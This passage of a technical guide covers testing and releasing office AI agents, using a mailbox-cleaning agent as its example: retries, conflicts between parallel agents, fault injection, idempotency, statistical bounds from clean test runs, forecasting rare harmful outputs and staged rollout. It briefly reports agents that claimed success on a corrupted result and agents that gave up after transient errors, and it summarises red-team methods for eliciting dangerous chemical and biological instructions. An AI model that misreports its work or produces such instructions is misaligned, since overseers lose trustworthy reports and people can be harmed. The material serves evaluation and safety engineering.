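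*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named this pattern. In a metastable failure, a trigger starts the overload and a sustaining effect continues it after the trigger is gone. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 cases at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them, and the outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours. In over half of the cases, engineers had to deliberately reduce the load, for example by rejecting requests. Most of the cases come from public incident reports, which favour severe outages. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), by researchers at Amazon, describes such failures as rare because existing safeguards deal with the vast majority of faults.

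The mailbox company is unlikely to bring down its email provider, but it could keep its own quota exhausted in the same way. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes 100 requests that switch to a backup model provider at the same moment, when its limit is 15 requests a minute. The provider rejects most of them. If they all wait exactly two seconds and try again together, they keep using up the quota. The suggested remedy is to wait

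min(30, 2ᵃ + *r*) seconds

after attempt *a*, where *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. The doubling does most of the work here, because *r* spreads the requests over only one second. A wider random range would be better. Even with perfect timing, 100 requests need nearly seven minutes at 15 a minute, so the harness must also be able to wait that long.

Google recommends randomized, increasing delays between retries, a limit on retries per request, and a retry budget for the whole program, such as 60 a minute. It also advises against retrying at several layers or retrying permanent errors, such as a malformed request. For an agent, the harness is the best layer to handle retries, and it should notify the model when it stops retrying a failed call.

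### Two agents and one record

Parallel agents can damage each other's work without causing any error message. Suppose two agents open the same supplier's record in the company's shared address book. One corrects the phone number and saves the record, then the other corrects the address and saves its own copy, which still has the old phone number. Database engineers call this a lost update. Another problem is a stale read, where an agent acts on information that has changed since the agent read it.

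Language models make both more likely because they think for so long between reading and writing, as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out. If others change a record at random *r* times a minute on average, the chance that it changes within *T* minutes is

1 − e^(−*rT*)

If a record changes every ten minutes on average, the chance that it changes between being read and being written is about 0.08% for ordinary software that takes half a second between the two steps, and 39% for an agent that takes five minutes.

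Giving each agent its own records to edit prevents lost updates but not stale reads. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case on a live group of servers. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty software version, and another had to create a trial copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second read the version number before the repair, so it built the copy from the faulty version. Both reported success, even though the first agent saw the new copy in its final check and judged it outside its task. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the correct version.

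Testers can count parallel work as correct if the result matches what the agents would have produced by working one after another in some order, a standard database engineers call serializability. On ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, uncoordinated agents met this standard in only 13% of trials. Standard remedies from databases saved little or no time. When agents locked records while using them, they often blocked each other and were only 4% faster than agents working one at a time. When they restarted after each conflict, they were 7% slower and used 83% more tokens. A system that notified agents of conflicting changes and had them repair only the affected steps was 1.4 times as fast as working one at a time, with results nearly as good.

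Those tasks were meant to cause conflicts, so ordinary work will have fewer, but a trial can easily have none. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) notes that current agent benchmarks don't test shared data under heavy simultaneous use. AOS-Bench has an accidental conflict in five of its medium workloads, where two tasks had to write different answers to the same file. The systems could do each task alone, but didn't get both right in any of 75 runs.

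For simple records, the harness can prevent lost updates with a version number. It saves a change only if the number is the same as when the agent read the record, and otherwise has the agent read the record again. In *S-Bus* (2026), where the last write replaced earlier ones, four agents writing to one shared entry overwrote each other without warning in all 20 trials.

### What happens when tools fail

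Fault injection means making tools fail on purpose to see how the agent responds. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) did this with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks such as booking flights and handling support tickets. The effects were small. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when timeouts were the only injected fault and in 93.75% when rate-limit errors were. With 80 runs of each kind, that is one failure versus five, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's more useful observation is that agents sometimes abandoned a task after a rate-limit error when they only needed to wait.

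Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. Their program, MCP-Injector, sits between an agent and tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They tested 25 tasks with two open-weight models, three harnesses and three random seeds. They ran each combination without the injector, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector introducing faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. With faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23.

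The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than gpt-oss-20b, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow a moderate difference either way. It also completed slightly fewer tasks with faults, 91.1% compared with 95.6%, but that difference may be due to chance. The harness seemed to matter more than model size, but this evidence is weak too, partly because some harnesses made more tool calls and so encountered more faults.

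The mix of faults was deliberately harsh. The researchers based it on problems reported in 1,774 public software projects, and because people tend to report faults that don't go away, 91% of the mix was permanent faults. If the only tool for a job never works, no agent can do the job properly, so a low score is partly unavoidable. Testers need to know whether the agent admits that it couldn't finish. The agents completed most runs, and the most common result was a completed task of lower quality, which a check for crashes would miss.

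Only 9 of the 1,905 faults injected in this study were transient or intermittent, so it barely tested the brief faults that heavy load causes, such as rate limits. Gupta tested brief faults, but on models that companies no longer use for demanding work. The mailbox company therefore can't use either study to predict how a current agent will cope with heavy load.

### Knowing whether an action happened

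A fault is most dangerous just after the agent acts. Suppose the agent sends a contract and the connection fails before the mail server replies. The agent can't tell whether the contract went out, so the recipient may get two copies if the agent tries again, or none if the agent assumes success.

An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Moving message 4711 to the trash is idempotent, but moving the oldest message to the trash isn't, because the second call will trash a different message. Sending an email isn't idempotent either, but a system can make it so with an idempotency key, a unique identifier for the intended action. Each retry carries the same key, and the receiving system ignores any request whose key it has already processed. The harness should create the key and save it before acting. If the model retries by writing a new call with slightly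 different wording, the harness may treat it as a new action and give it a new key.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested these safeguards in November 2026. The experiment replayed 96 saved model responses, so it tested the software around the model and not the model's decisions. Xu interrupted actions at chosen moments and used a separate record in the target system to check what had happened. In 200 cases where the software crashed after an action or received the same request twice, each of three simpler setups repeated the action 117 times. The full setup, which used keys and kept a durable record of every action, never repeated an action.

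The figure of 117 depends on which actions were chosen. In a related test with lost or delayed replies, the simpler setups duplicated every alert and every ticket update. They never duplicated a change that the target allowed only from a particular starting state, because the first change moved the ticket out of that state and the target rejected the second attempt.

Xu also switched off reconciliation, in which the software checks the target system after a crash to see whether the action took place. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 cases where the crash came after the action, the software couldn't determine whether it had happened. The key prevents an action from happening more than once but doesn't show whether it happened at all. Without reconciliation, a mailbox agent could tell an employee that a contract had gone out when it hadn't. With it, the harness would look for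 the message in the sent folder and mark the action as done or try again. If it still can't find out, it should leave the action open and alert a person.

These safeguards reduce speed. The full setup handled about one-seventh as many actions a second as the simplest one. On the slower of Xu's two machines, it handled three a second, barely enough for one agent that deletes half of a typical mailbox in 67 minutes. For a fleet, the record of actions could itself become a bottleneck, so the load tests should include it.

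### The load tests

The company should run these tests on a copy of the real system, with the real harness, full-sized mailboxes and outgoing mail redirected to a test address. It also needs a separate account with the model's provider, or the tests may use up the quota that employees rely on. Any stand-in for the mail server must enforce the real quotas and timeouts, or the agent would pass too easily.

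| Test | Load | What to record | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, 30 minutes each | Correct decisions per minute, waiting time, errors and retries | Fewer correct decisions per minute after adding agents; any skipped email that the agent doesn't report |
| Burst | 40 agents starting in the same second, then back to three | Agents that die, peak number of retries, time to recover | Lost work; errors or delays that continue ten minutes after the load drops |
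| Soak | The expected daily load for at least three days | Memory, disk space, logins, quotas and errors, every hour | A steady rise that will reach a limit in planned use; work that stops unnoticed |
| Injected faults | Normal load with faults in 5% and then 20% of tool calls | Every fault, the agent's response and the true state of the mailbox | A repeated action, a false report of success, or retries beyond the set limit |

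The figures in the table are starting points. The company should choose its own limits before it runs the tests, or it will be tempted to accept whatever results it gets.

As a ramp test increases the load, the number of correct decisions per minute should rise and then level off. A well-designed system at its limit rejects extra work and keeps handling the rest at the same rate. If the rate falls instead, the agents are spending capacity on retries or on work that nobody will use. Google recommends increasing the load until something breaks, even beyond the level planned for full use, because the breaking point shows how much spare capacity the system has. It also recommends testing sudden increases separately from gradual ones, since a gradual rise gives a system time to prepare, for instance by storing data it will need often.

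How the system behaves when load returns to normal is as important as how it behaves at the peak. If it stays slow after a burst, something is keeping it slow, and the company has to find the cause before release, starting with retries.

A soak test finds problems that need time to develop. If the harness uses 50 MB more memory every hour and the machine has 8 GB to spare, it will run out after 160 hours, almost a week. A two-hour test would show an increase of only 100 MB, which looks harmless, but the trend would be obvious after three days. The test should last longer than any cycle the system depends on, such as a daily quota. For a monthly limit, such as the provider's spending cap, the tester can set a much lower cap and reach it in an afternoon.

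Full-sized tests are expensive, at about $15 per typical mailbox. The company can run a cheaper version first by lowering the limits instead of adding agents. Four agents sharing a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute are as short of capacity as 40 agents sharing 500,000. If the agents pass, the company has to repeat the test at full size, as it does after a test with a low compaction trigger.

For the fault tests, the tester needs a mix of errors that an agent can recover from and errors that it can't.

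| Fault | How to inject it | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Refuse all calls for 60 seconds and state the waiting time | The agent keeps calling, or abandons the mailbox |
| Lost reply | Carry out the action but drop the reply | A second email, or a report that doesn't match the mailbox |
| Crash | Stop the harness between an action and its record | A repeated action, or one whose outcome nobody checks |
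| Permanent error | Make one tool fail every time | Endless retries, or an invented result |
| Hanging tool | Never reply | One agent's wait holds up the others |
| Incomplete result | Return 100 of 500 messages, with the marker for the next page | The agent reports that it has seen them all |
| Two faults together | Fail the mail server while the backup model is in use | Lost work, or no alert to a person |

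It is best to inject one fault at a time before combining them, and to include runs in which the injector changes nothing, to check whether the injector itself disturbs the agent. Iannillo and colleagues used fixed random seeds to decide when faults occur. This makes a failed run easier to repeat, though not exactly, because the model's answers can still vary.

### What only a fleet shows

Some failures can't occur when a tester runs only one agent. Forty agents form 780 pairs, any of which could conflict over a shared file, calendar or address book. Doubling the number of agents roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict.

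To test for conflicts, the tester gives two agents tasks that involve the same records and runs them on fresh copies of those records in three ways: the first agent before the second, the second before the first, and both together. The parallel run fails if the important facts in its result, such as phone numbers and deleted messages, match neither of the other two results. The tester should compare these facts rather than whole texts because agents vary in their wording. The tester should also vary the starting times, because a conflict may appear only if one agent reads a record in the few minutes before another changes it.

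The company should test whether one agent can use up a quota that other agents share. It can assign one agent to the mailbox with 120,000 messages and several to small ones, then check whether the small jobs still finish. If the large job uses up the quota, the harness needs a separate limit for each agent. The company should also run the agents alongside its other software, such as the invoicing system, which may share their quotas.

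Corrections may not reach every agent in time. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which one agent sends out a plan and another corrects it after a third has already started on the original. In the mailbox company, a manager might add a rule mid-morning that nobody may delete mail from a certain supplier. The tester should add such a rule during a run and measure how long each agent continues to break it. Agents that read the shared rules only at the start will keep breaking it until they finish, so the harness has to deliver the new rule to them or check deletions against it.

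The tests may show that the company doesn't need 40 agents at once. The provider's limit is enough for three agents at full speed. If all the mailboxes were typical, three agents at a time would finish them in about 16 hours, compared with 13 hours for 40 agents sharing the limit perfectly. With three at a time, the first three employees would have tidy mailboxes after 67 minutes, and the operating envelope would need to cover only three parallel agents.

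## How much a clean record proves

Suppose the mailbox company limits itself to three parallel agents, repeats its tests and finds no failures. The tests may still have missed rare failures, but the company can calculate a statistical upper limit on the failure rate if the test runs resemble full use, are independent of each other, and have their failures counted reliably.

### The rule of three

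The 95% upper bound is the failure rate *p* at which *n* independent runs would have had only a 5% chance of all being clean:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an agent completes n independent tasks without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

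The mailbox agent makes one decision per email, so each decision can count as a run. The table applies the rule to a typical mailbox of 20,000 messages.

| Clean decisions in the trial | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Errors the bound still allows in 20,000 later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2 |

The company's first trial had 150 messages. Even if the agent got all of them right, its error rate could be as high as 2%, which would mean 400 errors in a typical mailbox. These are the highest numbers compatible with a clean record, and the real ones may be much lower.

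A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so one error in 300 decisions raises it from 1% to 1.6%. The company also can't discard a failed trial and start again. If the true failure rate is 1%, a trial of 100 runs has a 37% chance of being clean, so a company that repeats the trial has a 75% chance of a clean one within three attempts.

Public safety tests for language models are often too small for the conclusions people draw from them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would pass that test 59% of the time. Reducing its chance of passing to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, more than the 2,100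 in the largest of the eight sets.

### Where the runs fall

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. If the company gets 300 clean runs on mailboxes too small to trigger compaction, the failure rate on such mailboxes is probably below 1%. The rate on larger mailboxes could be anything up to 100%. Twenty clean runs on larger mailboxes would give a bound of about 14%. A tester who pools all 320 runs gets a bound of 0.9%, which is wrong for the larger mailboxes.

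At the 30% failure rate from the inbox experiment, nine runs above the threshold have a 96% chance of revealing the failure. A tester needs 29 large runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 10% of them, and 299 if it occurs in 1%. The company should therefore decide whether its runs will be above or below the threshold before it decides how many to do.

The same reasoning helps divide a budget. In the earlier example of 5,000 tasks, with 1% above the threshold, the bound after 300 clean runs on small tasks still allows about 50 failures among the 4,950 small tasks, and all 50 large tasks could fail too. Another 20 clean runs on small tasks would lower the possible small-task failures from 50 to 46, while 20 clean runs on large tasks would lower the possible large-task failures from 50 to 7. The large runs cost more, but failures on large tasks are usually worse.

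If the 300 tasks are a random sample of real tasks, the rule gives a valid bound on the overall failure rate. But only about three of them will be among the largest 1%, and three clean runs leave the bound for those tasks as high as 63%.

The choice of test inputs matters as well as their number. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studied models that fail too rarely for ordinary benchmarks to measure, and found that their failures were concentrated on particular inputs. Taking a majority vote over more answers increased the concentration, because voting removed the inconsistent errors. If an agent already uses majority voting, a tester will therefore learn more from inputs similar to those that caused earlier failures than from another thousand ordinary ones.

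### Runs that resemble each other

Repeating a task adds less information than trying a new one, because an agent that handled an email correctly once will probably handle the same email correctly again. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which an agent never broke a certain rule in 456 runs. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the agent's violation rate would be 0.66%. But they covered only 114 tasks, and counting each task once raises the bound to 2.6%.

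Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would be as informative. If the tester runs each task *m* times, a common approximation is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always end the same way. Suppose the company reaches 300 clean runs by running 15 mailboxes 20 times each.

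| Correlation *ρ* | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

Measuring *ρ* requires some failures, so a clean record can't provide an estimate of it. Without data from earlier trials, the safe choice is to count mailboxes instead of runs.

In *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, the same model often failed on the same items when it repeated a task. The paper notes that some items may simply be hard, but whether or not that explains the failures, repeating a task adds little to the effective sample size.

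Copies of one model tend to fail alike. If 40 agents with the same model and settings all handle one tricky email correctly, the company has learned little more than it would from one agent. Having a different model check the work helps, but usually less than expected. If two models each misjudge 1% of emails independently, both will misjudge the same email once in 10,000, but if they misjudge the same 1%, it will happen once in 100. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes this effect in programs written by separate teams. An input that makes one program fail is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it as well.

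### Changes and missed failures

The rule also assumes that the agent stays the same. If the company rewrites the instructions after an error, or updates the model or harness, only the runs since that change count. The company should therefore lock the model and harness versions before it starts counting.

A clean record can also result from failures that nobody noticed. If reviewers notice a share *d* of all failures, the bound becomes

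3 / (*dn*)

If reviewers notice only half of an agent's failures, 300 clean runs show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 2%, instead of 1%. Road statistics also miss failures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) lists 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the United States but estimates the true number at 382. The company can measure the share of failures its reviewers notice by planting known errors among the decisions it gives them.

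The definition of a failure may be too narrow as well. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* describes a rule that the agent must check usage before refuelling. The agent followed the rule in all 181 runs where it applied, but in one of them it refuelled even though the reading was against refuelling. For the mailbox agent, a rule to check the sender before deleting an email would have the same weakness. The test should also cover whether the agent acted on what it found.

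When failures occur, the log should record the kind of each one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied logs that count a car's errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers. Conclusions drawn from such logs could be dangerously optimistic, even when an assessor tried to use them cautiously. A mailbox log has the same gap if it counts wrong decisions without separating deleted contracts from undeleted advertisements.

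### The limits of testing

Engineers debated this question for aircraft and nuclear plants long before anyone tested language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. A tester with one copy would wait over a million years on average for the first failure, and even with 10,000 copies the wait would be about 114 years.

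Removing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data on how six programs improved as engineers fixed each bug, and projected the trends to the required reliability. In one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. Butler and Finelli also considered running separately written programs side by side, which would help enormously if the programs failed independently, but experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates.

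Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for driverless cars. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. If the cars caused deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety by test driving alone before they release the cars.

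Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system is likely to continue without failing. For an observer who knows nothing about the system except that it has run for a time *t*₀ without failure, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without failure is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The chance that the clean record doubles in length is therefore one half. An observer who knows only that the mailbox agent has made 150 correct decisions should give it less than a 1% chance of getting the next 20,000 all right. Raising that chance to 95% would take 380,000 correct decisions, 19 times the planned use.

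Most office agents don't need the reliability of a flight system. If the mailbox company can accept one error in 10,000 decisions, it needs about 30,000 clean decisions to support that rate, assuming they are independent. At the prices in the earlier example, running the model on them would cost about $23. Checking them at ten seconds each would take 83 hours. A company that could accept only one error in ten million would need 30 million clean decisions, and checking those at the same rate would take about 83,000 hours, which is impractical.

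Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say the limit their argument sets depends on the system and the available evidence, so no single number applies to all software. They add that faster computers have made very long tests practical, but that doubts about the test setup and about who or what judges the results then matter more. Doubts about the judge apply to the 30,000 emails, since a tired reviewer may well make more than one mistake in 10,000.

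In their 1993 paper, they also doubt that stress tests are a good measure of reliability. Conventional software tends to fail on obscure combinations of events, so surviving a heavy load isn't evidence of a low failure rate under a normal one. Agents are a partial exception, because the number of compactions and items does affect how often they fail. Even so, stress tests are better for finding failures than for measuring how often they occur in ordinary use.

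### Starting from what is already known

People usually know something about a system before they test it. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion in December 2025, argued against Kalra and Paddock that nobody would develop a car without many precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. The useful question is how much the driving adds to that confidence.

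A Bayesian calculation can show how much a clean record proves. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates them as results come in. Few people can justify a complete prior, and a convenient but wrong one can produce unfounded confidence. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, requires the assessor to state only the part of the prior that the evidence supports. The method then considers every complete prior consistent with that part and uses the one that gives the worst result.

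Prior confidence in a system can reduce the testing it needs. Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles fall to 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target. That is still a lot of driving, and the assessor's prior confidence needs its own evidence.

Doubt about the system can also matter more than its expected performance. Strigini (2025) imagined that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in ten million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100 flights. A passenger on a new model would then face a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. Each safe flight reduces that chance, because a bad model would soon have an accident.

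Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, turned this reasoning into a method for expanding use gradually. Let *P* be the assessor's confidence, before the trial, that the system can never have a certain failure. If it can, let *q* be the failure rate. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next *m* are also clean is

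(*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (*P* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ)

Nobody knows *q*, so the method uses the value that makes the result lowest. That value is intermediate, because a very high rate would have shown up in the trial and a very low one would do little harm later.

For example, suppose the company is 90% confident that the agent can't delete mail without approval, and has seen 1,000 clean runs. The chance that the next 5,000 runs are all clean is then at least 94%, and it is lowest when *q* is about one in 2,700. Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no prior knowledge would put the chance at only 17%. The 1,000 runs raised the company's guarantee only from 90% to 94%, so most of the difference comes from its prior confidence.

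The table shows how confident the company would have to be at the start to have a 95% chance of no failure in the next stage.

| Length of the next stage | Prior confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 4% of the clean runs so far | 7% |
| 20% | 50% |
| The same number again | 82% |
| Five times as many | 92% |
| 100 times as many | 95% |

A company that is only 50% confident can therefore still progress slowly. After 5,000 clean runs it could allow 1,000 more, then 1,200, and so on. At 82% it could double the total each time. Each stage is a set number of runs, so adding agents finishes it sooner. If three agents have worked for ten days without failure and the next stage has five times as many runs, it would take three agents 50 days but 40 agents less than four days.

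The method works only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, and past and future tasks come from the same mix. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer's driving to predict safety in winter. A trial in small mailboxes has the same fault, so the 1,000 clean runs in the example must be in full-sized mailboxes. The calculation also no longer applies after a single failure, because that failure proves that the system can fail.

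The prior is the hardest part to justify for an agent based on a language model. Nobody can be 90% confident that a model will never misjudge an email, but the company might reasonably be that confident that a short program in the harness will block every deletion without recorded approval. Bishop and colleagues similarly suggest applying the method to simple safety monitors, which engineers can check thoroughly, rather than to the complex system being monitored. They also describe a version that starts from confidence in a very low failure rate instead of zero. However long the clean record becomes, this version can never predict greater reliability than that rate allows.

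Evidence from one setting can sometimes count in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much safe winter driving counts as evidence that the same car is safe in summer. In its example, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as much as about 120 clean summer ones. Agents are usually promoted the other way, from an easier setting to a harder one. Full use is then more dangerous than the trial, so the company can't use this method to count its small runs as evidence.

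Correlated tests weaken the Bayesian argument too. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) found that assuming independence makes little difference at first, but after a very long clean record it can give the most optimistic answer the evidence allows. Without that assumption, more clean tests can eventually lower the assessor's confidence, because tests that mostly repeat each other also produce long clean records. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), this drop in confidence doesn't occur if the system has a real chance of being free of faults. This is another reason to put the most important restrictions into simple software.

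### Forecasting from the worst cases

The methods so far treat each run as a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from a clean test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may comply if asked a thousand times. They define a query's elicitation probability as the share of replies to it that show the unwanted behaviour. A few queries usually account for much of the risk, so the researchers forecast how high the highest probabilities will be among many more queries.

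The method has five steps.

1. Collect a test set, for example 1,000 queries, from the same source as the queries in full use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query, either by sampling many replies or by reading from the model how likely it is to write a particular harmful text.
3. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which spreads out the very small values.
4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, calculate the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share.
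5. Extend the line to the size of full use. For 100,000 queries, find the score that only one query in 100,000 should reach, and convert it back to a probability.

The line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns, and the researchers assume the one that gives a straight line.

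Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 for one query in 10,000 and 1.69 for one in 100,000. The forecast elicitation probability for the worst of 100,000 queries is then about 2%. A test with one reply per query would probably have shown no failure.

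Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method gave too low a probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

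Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, and unlike the rule of three, a forecast doesn't give an upper bound. The line depends on only ten queries, so a different test set can give a noticeably different answer. This makes the method more useful as a warning than as proof of safety. If it predicts failures in full use, the company has good reason to stop, even with a clean record.

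The method of Jones and colleagues extends to more queries of the same kind. They state that they did not study what happens when the queries in full use differ from those in the test, and this is the important limit for an agent's trial. If a failure starts only above some threshold and every trial task falls below it, the results will contain no trace of the failure, and the fitted line would predict a low risk at any volume.

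Later work has mostly improved parts of the method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates individual rare events more precisely, and its estimates could replace the compute-intensive sampling in the second step. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used estimates from 30% of a set of 7,725 harmful queries to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, with good results. This was an easier test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and the queries were paraphrases of only 309 questions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that forecasts from a small set of tasks more accurately predict their worst results in a larger set.

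*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of realistic use can estimate how common a behaviour is, but is less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

The mailbox company could try the forecast on the saved states from its forced-compaction test. It would continue each session many times from the state after thirty compactions and count how often the agent breaks a rule. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole session. Dividing each of 40 typical mailboxes into four sessions would give 160 different starting points, slightly more than the smallest test set Jones and colleagues used. But they tested single replies and multiple-choice answers, not long runs with tools, so the company should first check that a forecast from some of its sessions predicts the worst results in the rest.

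## Releasing in stages, with canaries, caps and a tested stop

Tests that find no failures let the mailbox company put an upper bound on the agent's failure rate, but they can't rule out failures, so some will probably happen in real mailboxes. Releasing the agent in stages limits how much mail each failure can affect and gives the company time to notice it.

### From replay to approved actions

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that look after computer systems, recommends starting with replays of past work, then moving to a read-only shadow mode, actions that a person approves, and finally a canary. For the mailbox agent, the full sequence could look like this.

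| Stage | What the agent does | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Sorts an old copy of a mailbox | Deletions the owner would have regretted | Problems with today's mail |
| Shadow mode | Proposes actions on live mail | Disagreements with the owner | Effects of the agent's own actions |
| Approval | Acts once a person agrees | Whether real actions work and can be undone | Behaviour at full speed |
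| Canary | Acts alone in a few mailboxes | Failures in ordinary unsupervised use | Failures that need more load or unusual users |
| Widening | Acts alone in more mailboxes | Failures that start at the new level | Failures that start above it |
| Full use | Acts alone in all mailboxes | Slow and rare failures | Mistakes nobody has noticed yet |

Replay has an advantage over the live stages because the company already knows what happened next. It can restore a backup from a year ago, have the agent sort it, and check whether the owner later opened, answered or forwarded anything the agent deleted. But the backup lacks mail the owner had already thrown away, so it contains less junk than a live mailbox. The company should also break down the results by type of mail. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that decide how agents handle each task, warns that a good average can hide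 that a system helps with research but harms document work.

In shadow mode, the agent works on live mail, but the harness only records its proposed actions. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for high-risk uses because it lets a company check accuracy without putting patients at risk. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated agent workflows, advises saving each prediction when the agent makes it instead of reconstructing it from logs. It also advises recording who or what made each later correction, because not every edit is a reliable sign that the agent was wrong.

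*Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system for auditing shipping records in which the agent suggests an answer and human auditors still review every case. The auditors' normal work therefore supplies the correct answers with no extra work. This isn't quite shadow mode, since the auditors see the agent's answer and may lean towards it.

Shadow mode never shows the effects of the agent's actions. If the agent tries to move 100 advertisements to the trash and then lists the inbox again, the advertisements will still be there. The agent may then propose deleting them a second time or conclude that the delete command is broken. The harness could hide them, but then the company would be testing the agent on a simulated mailbox. Each action widens the gap between what the agent has "done" and what it sees, so the results become less informative as a run gets longer.

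When a preview isn't enough, for instance to test parallel runs, GitHub recommends shadow evaluation, in which the agent writes to a disposable copy. The company could set up a copy of a mailbox that also receives all new mail, but the copy has to be isolated from the live mailbox. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its workbook for engineers who run large services, warns that a test system and a live one can affect each other through a shared cache. A shared quota can have the same effect.

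Once a person approves an agent's actions, those actions have real effects. Many agents in use had reached about this stage by late 2025. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Agents in Production* that 68% of agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

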